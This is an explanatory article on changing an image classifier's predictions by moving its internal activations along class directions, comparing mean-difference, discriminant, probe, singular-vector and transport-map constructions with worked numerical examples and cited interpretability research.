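# Changing a classifier's predictions by moving its internal representations along class directions

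## What does it mean to intervene on a classifier's internal representation?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. An image classifier, for example, might label a photograph "basketball" or "Siberian husky". A neural-network classifier computes the label through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer is the input's activation at that layer, also called its latent representation. Intervening on it means changing these numbers, then running the remaining layers as usual. A common experiment is to move the activation of a husky photograph towards the activations of malamute photographs and check whether the network now returns "Alaskan malamute".

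People intervene on a classifier's internal representation partly to explain its decisions. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) count an aspect of the data as part of an explanation if changing it, with the other aspects held fixed, changes the classifier's output. Others want to correct a network's systematic mistakes. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) demonstrate this among other uses of directions inside vision networks. Some researchers also want to test a hypothesis about the mechanism behind a prediction.

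### Encoder, head and label

ResNet-50, a widely used image network from 2016, shows the parts. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters as about 150,000 numbers. After dozens of layers the network has computed 2,048 numbers for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid laid over the image. It averages these over the grid into a single vector of 2,048 numbers, and one last layer converts that vector into 1,000 scores, one per class. (*Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that puts the network to work on telescope images, sets out this layout.)

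An experimenter can cut such a network in two at any layer. The part before the cut is the encoder, f, which maps an input x to an activation h = f(x). The part after it is the head, g, which maps h to a vector of raw class scores, or logits, z = g(h). The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. If the cut falls just before the last layer, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write the head as z = Wh + b. Each class c has one weight vector w_c and one bias b_c, and its logit is the inner product of w_c with h, plus b_c. If the cut falls earlier, the head contains further nonlinear layers and this formula doesn't apply.

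Logits can be any real numbers. The network turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class c the probability exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it doesn't change the predicted label.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the activation has only two numbers and there are three classes, with all biases zero. The weight vectors are (2, 0) for malamute, (0, 1.5) for husky and (−1, 0) for basketball. A photograph with activation h = (1, 2) gets the logits 2, 3 and −1, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01, so the classifier labels it "husky". The logit margin is the logit of the desired class minus the logit of the currently predicted class. For malamute against husky, it is 2 − 3 = −1, and a positive margin would put malamute ahead.

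### Clouds of activations, and directions between them

An encoder maps each husky photograph in a dataset to a point in activation space. These points are samples from the class-conditional distribution for huskies. The class mean, μ_c, is the average activation over the class, and the within-class covariance describes how far and in which directions the points spread around that mean. These two quantities don't capture the full shape of the distribution. For example, if a class contains two very different kinds of photographs, its points may form two clusters, with the mean in the empty space between them.

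At the last layer, a classifier's representations of images from the same class can cluster tightly. Papyan and colleagues trained three families of networks on seven image datasets and continued training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The scatter within each class shrank towards zero, and the networks came closer to assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean representation. This result applies to training images late in training. Representations are more scattered in earlier layers and for images the network was not trained on.

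The clouds also depend on whether photographs are grouped by their true class or by the class the network assigns them, since the two differ where the network errs. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) used the network's own labels because they wanted to explain its predictions, including the wrong ones, which may hold the information needed to understand its failures.

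A direction is a vector v in activation space, and adding a multiple of v to a point moves the point in a straight line. A class direction is a vector meant to point from one class's points toward another's. The simplest is the mean of the target class's points minus the mean of the source class's points.

The usual reason for expecting straight lines to be useful in a space of 2,048 dimensions is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. An early sign of this came from networks that assign a vector to each word. In some of them, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman", as though one direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong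 version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are.

The strong version has counterexamples; for instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Hardly any result could refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that a feature that doesn't fit was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of this kind is definite only if it names one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. An example from their survey shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello, then used a linear classifier to predict the colour of each disc from the network's activations. Accuracy was between 62% and 75%. When they instead predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the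 opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

The choice of layer also matters. A classifier's head is linear, so directions have an obvious role at the last layer. According to Lee and colleagues, the theoretical results that support linear structure in language models cover only the final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch. So the fact that a direction works at one layer is only weak evidence that it will work at another.

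### Observing and intervening

The Othello experiment used a probe, which is a second classifier, usually a simple one, trained on the activations of a finished network to predict a property of the input. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places in a network without changing it. They trained probes on ResNet-50 to predict the 1,000 image classes of the ImageNet dataset. The error rate was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block they measured, and 31% after the last. They averaged each channel over the whole image before fitting, so the early results probably understate what the full activations contain. Later layers can only rearrange the information already present about the photograph, and they put it into a form from which a linear classifier can recover the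 class.

An accurate probe shows that a representation contains some information, but not that the classifier's head uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three whole numbers i, j and k. Its hidden layer holds the values i + j, i + j + k and k, which have output weights 0, 1 and 0. For the input 2, 3, 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first hidden value, but overwriting that 5 with 500 leaves the output at 9 because the first output weight is 0.

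Trained classifiers show the same gap. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and computes one vector, or token, for each, plus an extra "CLS" token that gathers evidence for the label. The model counted black squares and rectangles on a grid, from 1 to 10, with perfect test accuracy. Huang and Chang copied a token's activation from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image and checked whether the prediction changed. They also trained probes to predict the count from single tokens.

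| Token and depth | Can a probe recover the count? | Does copying the activation change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Object token, middle layers | Poorly | Yes, from 1 to 2 |
| Object token, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes, from 1 to 2 |

In the top row, the prediction surprisingly rose even though the copy added no object, since the copied token belonged to an object present in both images. Huang and Chang found this pattern across 20 image pairs, though all of them came from one network and a very artificial task. With three or four objects, the copies often restored only part of the count.

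*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for LLaVA-Next, a larger model that describes images in words. Linear probes predicted the ImageNet class well throughout the network, but setting every image token to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the descriptions. Coherence is a loose measure, since a fluent description can be wrong. Still, the model seems to have had little further use for much of the information that probes could read from the image tokens after layer 12. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests that some such information may be left over from earlier processing, and that later layers may never access it.

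Probes can still be useful. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many learned components and removed them in groups. Removing components that only the probe used changed the probe's readings but not the model's behaviour, while removing components that the probe and the model shared flipped the model's output far more often. A single probe can therefore mix components that matter to the model with components that do not. The method used to fit the probe also matters. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary least-squares probes predicted their target but gave poor directions for intervention, while probes with a penalty on large weights, tuned on the results of interventions, did much better. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews two earlier experiments on language models with contrasting results. One used a probe to adjust activations, which improved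 performance on examples that test subject-verb agreement. The other removed properties that probes could predict very well, which often did little harm to the model's performance on its main task.

To find out what the head does with an activation, one has to change the activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the operation as do(h := h̃): replace the activation at a chosen layer by a fixed value h̃ and leave the rest of the computation intact. For a class direction the new value is

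h̃ = h + αv,

where α is the size of the step, and the new label is the class with the largest score in g(h̃). Everything upstream stays fixed. The photograph is the same, the encoder's weights are the same, and the encoder does not run again. Any change in the label therefore comes from the head's response to αv. At an earlier layer, where the activation is a grid of vectors, the experimenter must also choose whether to add αv in every cell or only in some.

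With v = (1, −1) and α = 0.5, the activation in the miniature classifier moves from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5), and the logits become 3, 2.25 and −1.5. The margin of malamute over husky rises from −1 to 0.75, so the label changes to "malamute". The flip rate is the share of inputs whose label changes to the target class after such a move.

### Three claims about a direction

It is easy to run together three claims about a class direction v, and they need different evidence.

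- **Separation.** The activations of the two classes lie in different places along v. Observation is enough to test this.
- **Effect.** Adding αv to an activation changes the predicted label. Only an intervention can test this.
- **Reliance.** When the classifier labels ordinary photographs, differences along v are part of what leads it to one label over the other.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the first two in similar terms. "Representation formation" means that some linear map predicts a feature from the activation with an average error below a stated tolerance. "Representation use" means that a specified intervention on the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. The adding network is an example of separation without effect.

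An edit can also have an effect on a prediction when the classifier does not rely on the edited value. For example, the miniature classifier could have a third activation value that is zero for every real photograph, with a weight of 5 in the malamute score and 0 elsewhere. Raising that value from 0 to 1 would lift the husky photograph's malamute logit from 2 to 7 and flip the label, even though no photograph has ever received its label because of that value. The edited vector is an off-distribution activation, one unlike any that real inputs produce, so the flip shows only how the head behaves on activations it never otherwise receives. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues have the same worry about explanations in general. It does not help a rejected loan applicant, for instance, to learn that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

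Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits of such evidence with an example from language models, which often refuse harmful requests. Suppose that editing a certain activation makes a model refuse. The experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit would work on new kinds of prompt. A flipped label on one husky photograph supports a similarly narrow claim, which anyone can check by running the head on h and on h + αv and comparing the labels.

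How much of this matters depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to correct a misclassified photograph needs the edit to change the prediction, and some assurance that it leaves other predictions alone. Herdt and Otero Baguer asked why a network predicts one class over another, such as malamute over husky. To answer that, the edit has to change something the network relies on to make the prediction.

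## How is a direction between two classes constructed?

The miniature classifier example used the direction (1, −1), which was chosen by hand. For a real network, the direction has to be computed from data, usually the activations of labelled images, or from the weights of the head. Several standard methods do this, and they can give different directions even on very simple data.

A second invented example shows by how much. Activations again have only two numbers. The source class has mean (0, 0), the target class has mean (2, 0), and both form Gaussian clouds with the same covariance matrix, Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Within a class, each number has variance 1, and the two numbers rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.8. Only the first number differs between the classes on average. With unlimited data, the recipes give these directions, where μ_s and μ_t are the mean activations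 of the source and target classes and w_s and w_t are the head's weight vectors for them:

| Construction | Formula | Direction in the example | Angle from the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | μ_t − μ_s | (2, 0) | 0° |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | Σ⁻¹(μ_t − μ_s) | (5.56, −4.44) | 38.7° |
| Logistic probe without a penalty | weights that best predict the class | (5.56, −4.44) | 38.7° |
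| Difference of head weights | w_t − w_s | (5.56, −4.44), for an ideal head | 38.7° |
| Leading singular vector of differences between random pairs | first right singular vector | (0.94, 0.33) | 19.3°, on the other side |

### Subtracting the class means

The difference of means requires only labelled activations from the two classes at the chosen layer. One averages the activations in each class and subtracts the source mean from the target mean, with no training and no settings to tune. Adding this difference to every source activation moves the source mean exactly to the target mean without changing the shape of the source distribution.

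Adding μ_t − μ_s to the source-class representations gives both classes the same mean with the smallest average squared change. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves this among affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that alter only the source class. Any such map that equalizes the means must move the source representations by μ_t − μ_s on average, and any variation around that average increases the average squared change.

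Once the means coincide, no linear classifier can distinguish the edited source activations from the target activations better than a constant guess. A nonlinear classifier still might, because the shift doesn't change the covariance or higher central moments. The construction therefore works best for classes that differ mainly in their means, and less well when a class splits into separate clusters.

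### Directions that separate the classes

Another option is to train a linear probe to tell the two classes apart and use its weight vector, which is perpendicular to its decision boundary. The probe is trained on the same labelled activations, but the training objective varies. Logistic regression maximises the probability of the correct labels, a support vector machine maximises the margin between the classes, and ridge and lasso regression fit the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Researchers who look for concepts such as "striped" inside image networks call the resulting vectors concept activation vectors and most often compute them with a support vector machine.

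Fisher's linear discriminant reaches a similar vector by formula, as the inverse of the within-class covariance times the mean difference. It assumes that the two classes share one covariance matrix. If they are also Gaussian, no classifier of any kind makes fewer errors. In the example,

Σ⁻¹ = [[2.78, −2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]], so Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (5.56, −4.44).

The second number has the same average in both classes, but its weight of −4.44 helps separate them by cancelling noise. The two numbers share most of their variation within a class, so subtracting part of the second from the first removes fluctuations unrelated to the class. With equally common classes, a boundary on the first number alone would misclassify about 16% of inputs, while the discriminant misclassifies about 5%.

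The angle between the discriminant and the mean difference depends on the shape of the clouds, not their size. Dividing Σ by 100 multiplies the discriminant by 100 but leaves the angle at 38.7 degrees. The two directions coincide when the clouds are round or when the mean difference lies along one of their axes.

A penalty on the weights moves a probe from the least-squares direction towards the mean difference. In the example, ridge regression with penalty λ on the squared weights gives a vector proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8). The angle between this vector and the mean difference is 38.7 degrees with no penalty, 21.8 degrees with λ = 1, and 4.6 degrees with λ = 9. This may partly explain why, in *Pretty Linear Liars*, penalised probes gave better directions for intervention than ordinary least-squares probes.

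A probe's weights also depend on the units of the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proved in *Navigating Neural Space* that multiplying one coordinate of the activations by a factor γ divides the matching weight of an unpenalised logistic probe by γ, but multiplies the matching entry of the mean difference by γ. The probe's weight has to shrink to keep its predictions unchanged. But if the weights are used as a direction of movement, scaling up a coordinate leads to less movement along it, even though the classes are now further apart there.

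At the last layer, the direction can be computed directly from the classifier's weights, without any images. The logit margin of target over source is (w_t − w_s)·h + b_t − b_s, so moving h by αv changes this margin by α(w_t − w_s)·v. For a step of fixed length, the margin increases most when the step points along w_t − w_s. In the miniature classifier of three dog and ball classes, this direction for malamute over husky is (2, −1.5). The difference is also better defined than either weight vector alone, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all logits equally, which changes neither the softmax output nor the difference.

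In the two-cloud example, if the head returned the true class probabilities, w_t − w_s would equal the discriminant. At earlier layers the head is nonlinear, so there is no single weight vector to use as the direction. The gradient of the margin with respect to the activation can be used instead, but it varies by input.

### Encoding and decoding directions

Some of the recipes point along (2, 0) or near it, and the others point along (5.56, −4.44). All of them are valid, but they serve different purposes. The discriminant is a decoding direction, used to read the class off an activation, while the mean difference is an encoding direction, which describes how activations change when the class changes.

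Neuroscientists met the same problem in brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two recording channels. One picks up a brain signal a plus the heartbeat b, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The recording is

h = a·(1, 0) + b·(1, 1).

The vector (1, 0) that multiplies the signal is the encoding direction, and (1, 1) is the direction of the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the decoding direction is (1, −1). Its weights on the two channels are of equal size, although the second channel contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used these weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

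In general, a good decoding direction w satisfies w·s = 1 for the signal direction s and w·d = 0 for the distractor d. It has to turn away from s as far as it takes to become perpendicular to d. Haufe and colleagues also gave a formula for going back from decoding to encoding. If z = w·h is the score that w extracts, the encoding direction, which they call the pattern, is

cov(h, z) / var(z).

This is the slope from regressing each activation value on the score, which in matrix form is Σw / (w·Σw). For the discriminant in the example, Σw = (5.56 − 3.56, 4.44 − 4.44) = (2, 0) and w·Σw = 11.11, so the pattern, the change in activation per unit of score, is (0.18, 0). The class means are 11.11 apart in score, and multiplying the pattern by 11.11 gives the mean difference, (2, 0).

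The formula assumes that whatever the score doesn't explain is uncorrelated with the score, and its output is only as good as the decoder w. For example, the poorer decoder (1, 0) uses only the first number. The pattern computed from it over both classes together points along (2, 0.8), about 22 degrees from the mean difference, because the noise in the first number is correlated with the noise in the second.

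Pahde and colleagues replace the score with the class label. With labels 0 and 1, cov(h, t)/var(t) equals the difference of means, which gives a second reason to use that difference, since it is also the encoding direction under the signal and distractor model. To test this direction, they planted known concepts in three image datasets: they added timestamps to some photographs of melanomas, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated synthetic birds with each species marked by one body part. For every image, they recorded how the activation changed when they added the concept, and took that change as the true direction.

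In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network from 2014, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than a support vector machine's weights were, but the weights separated the images better. This measure of closeness favours the difference of means, which equals the average of the changes that Pahde and colleagues recorded if images with and without a timestamp are otherwise alike. It is still the appropriate measure for an encoding direction, and they recommend the support vector machine's weights for detecting whether a concept is present. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* tested a language model and found the same pattern. Logistic regression classified best but steered the later layers worse than the class means did.

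Both of these approaches need labels, but the method of Doumanoglou and colleagues learns pairs of encoding and decoding directions without them. It works on the activation vectors of single grid cells, each of which corresponds to an image patch, and learns a set of linear detectors that assign each patch to a small number of clusters. A detector's weights are a decoding direction, and applying the pattern formula to its scores gives the matching encoding direction.

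With many concepts, the formula can mix one concept into another's direction. A patch that shows a car seldom shows a tree, so car scores and tree content are negatively correlated, and the car direction would include a reduction in tree content. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by computing the covariance and variance only over patches that contain the concept. They also penalise a detector whose weights are not perpendicular to the encoding directions of other concepts. Another training term rewards directions for which the network's own prediction is uncertain when activations are moved to the point where every detector's output is uncertain. This ties the directions to something that affects the head's output.

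The method recovered the true encoding directions on synthetic data with three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions. The pattern formula did worse without the restriction to patches that contain the concept, even when it was given the true signal values. The synthetic data followed the signal and distractor model that the method assumes, so this test checks that the estimator works but gives little evidence about whether real networks fit the model.

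### If the readout is unknown

The signal and distractor model provides one argument for the difference of means. Nora Belrose gave another in a 2023 post on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. She considered which direction is safest to push along when the rest of the network determines the class from some linear score β·h + a, but the experimenter doesn't know β.

Belrose assumes only that the hidden score predicts the experimenter's labels with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, where the loss is convex and never rises as the score moves towards the correct label. Cross-entropy and the support vector machine's hinge loss both meet these conditions. Belrose calls such a score admissible. The labels can be noisy, or can describe a concept that is only correlated with the one the network uses.

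The argument has two steps. The first shows that every admissible score rises along the mean difference δ = μ_t − μ_s, meaning that β·δ > 0. Suppose instead that β·δ ≤ 0, so the average score in the target class is no higher than in the source class. By convexity, replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the loss. Because the target average is no higher than the source average, replacing both with the overall average cannot increase the loss either. The score is now constant, so the original score was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption that it was better.

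The second step shows that no other direction has this property. If a direction u is not a positive multiple of δ, giving β a large enough component perpendicular to δ and opposed to u produces an admissible score that falls along u. In the two-cloud example, a head that applies a small multiple of β = (1, 2) to the activation is admissible, since β·(2, 0) = 2 is positive. A push along the discriminant lowers this head's score, because (1, 2)·(5.56, −4.44) = −3.33, while a push along the mean difference raises it.

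So the difference of means is worst-case optimal, because it is the only direction that moves every admissible score the right way. This guarantees the sign of the change but not its size, since an admissible β can be arbitrarily small. The guarantee also applies only to a linear score for two classes. After an early layer the head is nonlinear, and with 1,000 classes a third class may overtake both. When β is known, as it is at the last layer, the best direction for raising the score is β itself.

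### Singular vectors of paired differences

Sometimes activations come in pairs, such as those from the same photograph before and after an edit. One can then take the difference within each pair, stack the n differences as the rows of a matrix, and compute its singular value decomposition. The first right singular vector is the unit vector along which the differences have the largest total squared length, and each later one maximizes the same quantity among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so one must orient it from the source class to the target class. This method assumes that the change of class is the largest change the pairs have in common.

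Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, used this method on models that answer questions about images. They collected pairs in which a barely visible change to the image, such as a smudge on the lens, changed the model's answer. For 255 such pairs, with activations of 4,096 numbers, the leading direction captured between 15.6% and 21.2% of the squared differences at the two layers they highlight, compared with 0.6% for random Gaussian data. The differences therefore share a strong common direction, though around four fifths of the change lies outside it. They note that the remainder, and perhaps part of the leading directions too, may reflect the particular image, question or smudge.

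They deliberately skipped the usual step of subtracting the average difference before the decomposition, because the average may hold the shift they were looking for. This happens in the two-cloud example. When source and target points are paired at random, the uncentred decomposition gives (0.94, 0.33), about 19 degrees from the mean difference. Centring first gives the direction (1, 1), which is the long axis of the clouds and would be the same if the classes had identical means.

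Examples of huskies and malamutes have no natural pairing, and pairing them at random adds the variation within both classes to every difference. For classes like these, the average of the differences, which equals the difference of the class means, is usually the better summary.

### Maps between whole distributions

A constant shift gives the source cloud the target's mean but keeps the source's spread. If malamute activations vary more than husky activations, or vary along other directions, the shifted husky points will not fill the malamute cloud. Singh and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest affine edit that matches both the mean and the covariance. The answer is

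h′ = μ_t + W(h − μ_s), with W = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2),

where Σ_s and Σ_t are the two covariance matrices and Σ^(1/2) is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. If both clouds are Gaussian, this is also the optimal transport map, the cheapest way to rearrange one cloud into the other when the cost of moving a point is the squared distance. The formula requires covariance matrices of full rank, meaning that neither cloud is completely flat in any direction.

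The displacement of a point is h′ − h = (μ_t − μ_s) + (W − I)(h − μ_s), where I is the identity matrix. The first term, the difference between the class means, is the same for every point. The second depends on where the point lies within its class, and is zero for every point only when W = I, which happens when the two covariances are equal. The map then shifts every point by the mean difference. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) concludes that steering by the mean difference implicitly assumes equal covariances.

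In the two-cloud example the covariances are equal, so every point moves by (2, 0). If the target's correlation were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the matrix W would be [[1.67, −1.33], [−1.33, 1.67]], which shrinks the source cloud to a third of its length along its long axis and triples its width. No single vector would then describe how every point moves. The source mean would still move by (2, 0), but a source point at (1, 1) would move by (1.33, −0.67), and one at (1, −1) would move by (4, −2).

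Singh and colleagues tested both maps on gender bias. They took language-model activations for short biographies, moved the men's activations to match the women's, and trained a classifier to predict which of 28 professions each person had. They measured bias as the typical gap between men and women in the share of correct predictions. With the language model BERT, the gap was 0.155 before any edit, 0.141 after matching the means, and 0.093 after matching the covariances as well, while accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.5%. In a second experiment on dialect and sentiment in tweets, the two maps did about equally well.

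The researchers trained the profession classifier after the edit, so these results show how much information about gender each map leaves behind, not how a head trained before the edit would respond to the moved activations. Applying either map requires knowing which activations belong to the source class. Singh and colleagues trained a small network to recognise them, with 96.8% accuracy. When the classes are the classifier's own, its predicted label can be used instead.

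A full covariance matrix is expensive to estimate, and Activation Transport does without it. This method, which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, treats each activation value separately. It sorts the n source values and the n target values of one coordinate, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on up, and fits a straight line by least squares:

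T(a) = ωa + β, with ω = Σ ã_i b̃_i / Σ ã_i² and β = m_t − ω m_s.

The sums run over the sorted pairs, and ã_i and b̃_i are the sorted source and target values minus their respective averages, m_s and m_t. If the target values have the same distribution as the source values apart from a shift, ω is 1 and the map adds a constant. If they are twice as spread out, ω is 2. Several earlier steering methods for language models in effect set ω = 1 and differ only in how they compute the constant.

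A strength λ between 0 and 1 blends the original activation h with the transported activation T(h), as (1 − λ)h + λT(h). The authors fit the map on only a few hundred samples, so they consider it unreliable in the tails. When the aim is to suppress a behaviour, they leave unchanged any value outside the range seen in the source data. They fit the layers in order, running the network again with the earlier maps in place, so that each new map is fitted to the activations it will receive in use.

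Because Activation Transport works coordinate by coordinate, it ignores correlations between coordinates. In the altered example, where the target's correlation is −0.8, each coordinate has variance 1 in both classes, so Activation Transport would shift every point by (2, 0) and leave the correlation at 0.8.

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes LinEAS, which keeps the same kind of map, with one scale and one constant per activation value, but trains the maps at all layers together. The training loss adds up, over layers and coordinates, the mean squared gap between the sorted source values after the edit and the sorted target values. Training therefore adjusts each layer's map according to its effect on later layers too. A penalty can push most scales to 1 and most constants to 0, so that the edit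 changes few values. LinEAS needed only 32 source and 32 target examples, but it requires gradient training through the network, whereas Activation Transport uses a closed formula. Both methods come from work on systems that generate text and images, but their mathematics doesn't depend on generation, so the source and target samples could also come from two classes, such as huskies and malamutes.

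The direction can also vary from point to point because of how the classifier was built. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers whose output can never change faster than their input, using a loss derived from optimal transport. They proved that for an ideal network of this kind, the gradient at an input points along the line to the point in the other class that the transport plan pairs with it. They change pixels instead of activations, and the result doesn't apply to ordinary networks, whose gradients are often noisy.

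### Choosing the layer, the images and the labels

Every construction so far starts from a given set of activations, and the choice of that set can matter more than the formula. Simple properties such as colours and edges tend to appear in early layers and more abstract ones near the output, so a direction between two dog breeds is more likely to exist late in the network. The last layer also has the advantage that the direction can be compared with the head's weights. At earlier layers, one must also decide how to reduce a grid of vectors to a single vector. Averaging over the cells, for instance, discards any information about position.

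The number of images limits how precisely the direction can be estimated. The estimated mean difference has an expected squared error equal to the total within-class variance times (1/n_s + 1/n_t), where n_s and n_t are the numbers of images in the two classes. Suppose each activation has 2,048 numbers, each with variance 1, and the true mean difference has length 9. With 50 images per class, the error also has a length of about 9, and the estimate typically points about 45 degrees away from the true direction. With 1,000 images per class, the angle drops to about 13 degrees.

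Fisher's discriminant needs much more data. A covariance matrix for 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and it can't be inverted with fewer than 2,050 images from the two classes combined. A common remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal, which, as with ridge regression, pulls the result towards the difference of means. Another is to pool the within-class covariance over all 1,000 classes, if their activations are spread in similar ways. Singh and colleagues compressed the activations of their largest model to 768 numbers before fitting their maps. Probes have a related weakness. In simulations by Pahde and colleagues, the weights of a support vector machine trained on overlapping classes changed direction from one random sample to the next, while the difference of means remained stable.

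Whether to group images by true or predicted class depends on what the direction is for. Grouping by true class gives the direction in which activations change when the dog changes, while grouping by predicted class gives the direction in which they change when the network's prediction changes. The two directions nearly agree for an accurate classifier, but they can differ greatly for a poor one. Suppose the two-cloud example had a bad head that uses only the second number, so that w_t − w_s = (0, 1). The difference of means by true label is (2, 0), and moving along it doesn't change this head's margin. The difference by predicted label points along (0.8, 1), and moving along it raises the margin.

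At the last layer, adding the difference between the two groups' means always raises the target class's margin over the source class when the images are grouped by predicted label, because every image the network assigns to the target class has a positive margin and every image it assigns to the source class has a negative one. Herdt and Otero Baguer's directions use predicted labels. Jung and colleagues likewise define a changed answer relative to the model's prediction for the original image, whether or not that prediction was correct. Since a direction built from predicted labels raises the margin by construction, the increase is not evidence that the network has learned anything true about dogs.

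More data won't remove the effect of confounds, which are properties that differ between the classes for reasons unrelated to the class itself. Suppose that 80% of the husky photographs and 20% of the malamute photographs show snow. Let s be the change in activation from changing the breed from husky to malamute, and d the change from adding snow. If the two changes add, the difference of means from husky to malamute is s − 0.6d. The snow term remains because averaging removes a distractor only when it is independent of the label. A probe will also pick up snow because it helps predict the label, and a transport map will move snowy activations towards snowless ones.

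One remedy is to balance the groups, either by using the same proportion of snowy photographs in both or by computing the difference separately for snowy and snowless photographs and averaging the two. This works only for properties that someone has labelled. Another remedy is to use pairs that differ in only one respect, as in the timestamp experiment, but turning a husky into a malamute without changing the rest of the photograph is far harder than adding a date.

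## Why does moving an activation along the direction change the predicted label?

At the last layer, a step along the direction adds a fixed amount to each class's logit, and the predicted label changes once another class has the largest logit. At earlier layers, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so adding fixed amounts only approximates the change in the logits, and the approximation is poor for large steps.

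### The critical step

The logit margin of a target class t over a source class s, m(h) = (w_t − w_s)·h + b_t − b_s, is linear in h, so a step αv adds α(w_t − w_s)·v to it wherever the activation starts. The margin reaches zero at the critical step,

α* = −m(h) / ((w_t − w_s)·v).

The numerator depends on the photograph and the denominator on the direction. If the denominator is zero, v lies in the null space of the margin, and moving any distance along it leaves the margin unchanged. In the miniature classifier, the husky photograph has a margin of −1 and the direction (1, −1) adds 3.5 to it per unit of α, so malamute's score passes husky's at α ≈ 0.29.

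The two-cloud example shows how the choice of direction matters. The source mean is (0, 0) and the target mean is (2, 0). If the classes are equally common and the head returns the true class probabilities, the margin is

m(h) = 5.56h₁ − 4.44h₂ − 5.56,

which is −5.56 at the source mean. From there, the two main directions, scaled to length 1, compare as follows:

| Direction | Margin gained per unit of distance | Distance to the boundary | Position after twice that distance | Mahalanobis distance from there to the target mean |
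|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 5.56 | 1.00 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Discriminant, (0.78, −0.62) | 7.11 | 0.78 | (1.22, −0.98) | 0.98 |

The discriminant is the shortest route to the boundary because the margin rises fastest along it. Doubling the step along the mean difference lands exactly on the target mean, while doubling the step along the discriminant lands on the mirror image of the source mean across the boundary. Both points have a margin of +5.56, so the margin alone doesn't show which is more typical of the target class. The Mahalanobis distance, √((h − μ)·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)), measures how far a point is from a mean in standard deviations of the cloud. The mirror-image point is 0.98 from the target mean by this measure, a modest distance given that about 62% of real target activations lie farther away.

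If we measure distance in standard deviations from the start, the mean difference becomes the shorter route to the boundary, at 1.67 compared with 1.74 along the discriminant. In general, the step to the boundary with the smallest Mahalanobis length points along Σ(w_t − w_s), which is the mean difference for an ideal head.

A step long enough for the source mean is too short for some source activations, because their margins vary. A step of 1.00 along the mean difference puts only half of the source cloud on the target side. A step of 2.00 moves the source cloud onto the target cloud, so the head assigns the target label to 95% of the shifted activations, the same share as for real target activations. The doubled discriminant step also gives 95%, because it raises every margin by the same 11.11.

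### When a third class gets in the way

With more than two classes, a positive margin over the source class isn't enough. Suppose that a step α from class A towards class B gives these logits:

A = 4 − 2α, B = 2α, C = 3 + 0.5α.

B's logit overtakes A's at α = 1, where both are 2, but C's is already 3.5. The predicted label changes from A to C at α = 0.4 and becomes B only at α = 2, twice the step calculated from the margin between A and B alone.

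The target has the largest logit when, for every other class k,

α(w_t − w_k)·v > z_k − z_t,

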